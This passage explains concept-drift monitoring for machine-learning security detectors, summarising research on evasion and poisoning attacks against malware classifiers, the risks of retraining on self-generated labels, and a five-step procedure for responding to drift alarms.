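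The oracles need true labels, because an oracle trained on the detector's own labels would show how the detector's verdicts had changed but not whether they had improved. Drago and colleagues offer a partial alternative that needs no labels. In one version, their monitor shuffles the values of one feature and counts how many of the model's predictions change. If shuffling transfer size changed 2% of predictions last month and changes 10% now, the model relies on transfer size much more than before. They tested the method on NSL-KDD, the old collection of network connections, arranged to produce sudden drift.

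### Can an attacker get past a drift detector?

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier paired with one of two drift detectors, Transcendent or CADE. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class. In most tests, reviewers checked the 500 files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual. An attack succeeded only if the classifier called the malicious file benign and the file was not among those 500.

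Some alterations fooled the classifier almost every time, but the strongest ones could be less successful overall because CADE, a drift detector, ranked the altered files as highly unusual. Adding more poisoned files to the training data could also make an attack less successful. A drift detector can therefore catch files that the classifier misses, even though it wasn't designed to stop attacks.

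The two drift detectors reacted differently to the same kinds of file. CADE rates a file far from every known class as unusual, but Transcendent can rate it as typical if it also lies far from the boundary, as in the backup example. This difference is a good reason not to rely on one drift detector, but it is weaker evidence that using both would be safe, because the researchers did not test them together and both used the same kind of learned representation of the files.

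The researchers also assumed that reviewers always gave the right label and could check 500 of each month's roughly 4,100 or 6,200 files. A company can't review 8% to 12% of its network flows, so an unusual flow would have to rank much higher to be reviewed.

### What should happen after an alarm?

Retraining the detector on the latest data, the obvious response to a drift alarm, can make matters worse if the detector labeled that data itself. The alarm suggests that the model has become unreliable, so its newest labels may be its worst. In the example above, the detector produces 600 wrong "threat" labels in its first week and 1,600 in a week two months later.

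Retraining can also stop the drift alarm without correcting the detector's errors. Once the model has trained on its new labels, its scores may look confident again, and if the monitor adopts the latest data as its reference, the measured drift returns to zero. Drago and colleagues' framework switches off its monitor while the model adapts, then takes the last batch as the new reference. This is reasonable in their design because the model adapts to true labels. With self-labels, the same procedure would build the errors into the monitor's reference.

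When DroidEvolver's drift check flags a model as ageing, the system retrains that model on labels chosen by a vote of its other models. In Barbero and colleagues' two-year test, this kept performance stable until the last four months, when poor pseudo-labels made it worse. The drift check had rejected more correct predictions than it kept, perhaps because it compared new apps with too small a sample of old ones.

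A safer response separates the decision to investigate from the decision to retrain:

1. Stop training on the detector's own labels, but keep the detector running. If it is causing immediate harm, switch to an earlier version.
2. Draw a sample of the events behind the alarm and have reviewers label them, using evidence from outside the detector.
3. Find the cause. If the network has changed harmlessly, add verified examples of the new behaviour. If wrong labels have entered the training data, remove them and everything that depended on them. If there is an attack, deal with it before its traffic enters any profile of normal behaviour.
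4. Retrain, and compare the new version with the current one on the reference set and on a sample of recent events with true labels.
5. Put the new version into use only if it does better, and restart the monitor with verified data as its reference.

Step 4 is necessary even when all the new labels are correct. In Han and colleagues' experiments, several methods did worse after an update with few correct labels than with no update. The table shows the errors on one set of supercomputer logs after a single update, with labels for at most 30% of the new data. "Unlearning" is an earlier method that corrects a model using its known mistakes.

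| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 |
| Unlearning | 3,350 | 105 |
| Transcendent, adapted to anomaly detection | 1,508 | 552 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 |

The adapted Transcendent removed more than a third of the false alarms but missed four times as many anomalies as the model without an update. A team that audited only alerts would have considered it a great improvement, because they would not have seen the missed anomalies.

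Waiting to update a detector can also make it less accurate. On the same logs, OWAD's F1 score on the third test date was about 65 if it had updated on the first date, but below 45 if it had waited until the second. Han and colleagues think a larger shift is harder to correct. They also describe these logs as extremely irregular, so waiting may do less harm on a steadier system. A company that pauses self-training still needs reviewers who can supply true labels soon afterwards, or the detector will become outdated as the network changes.
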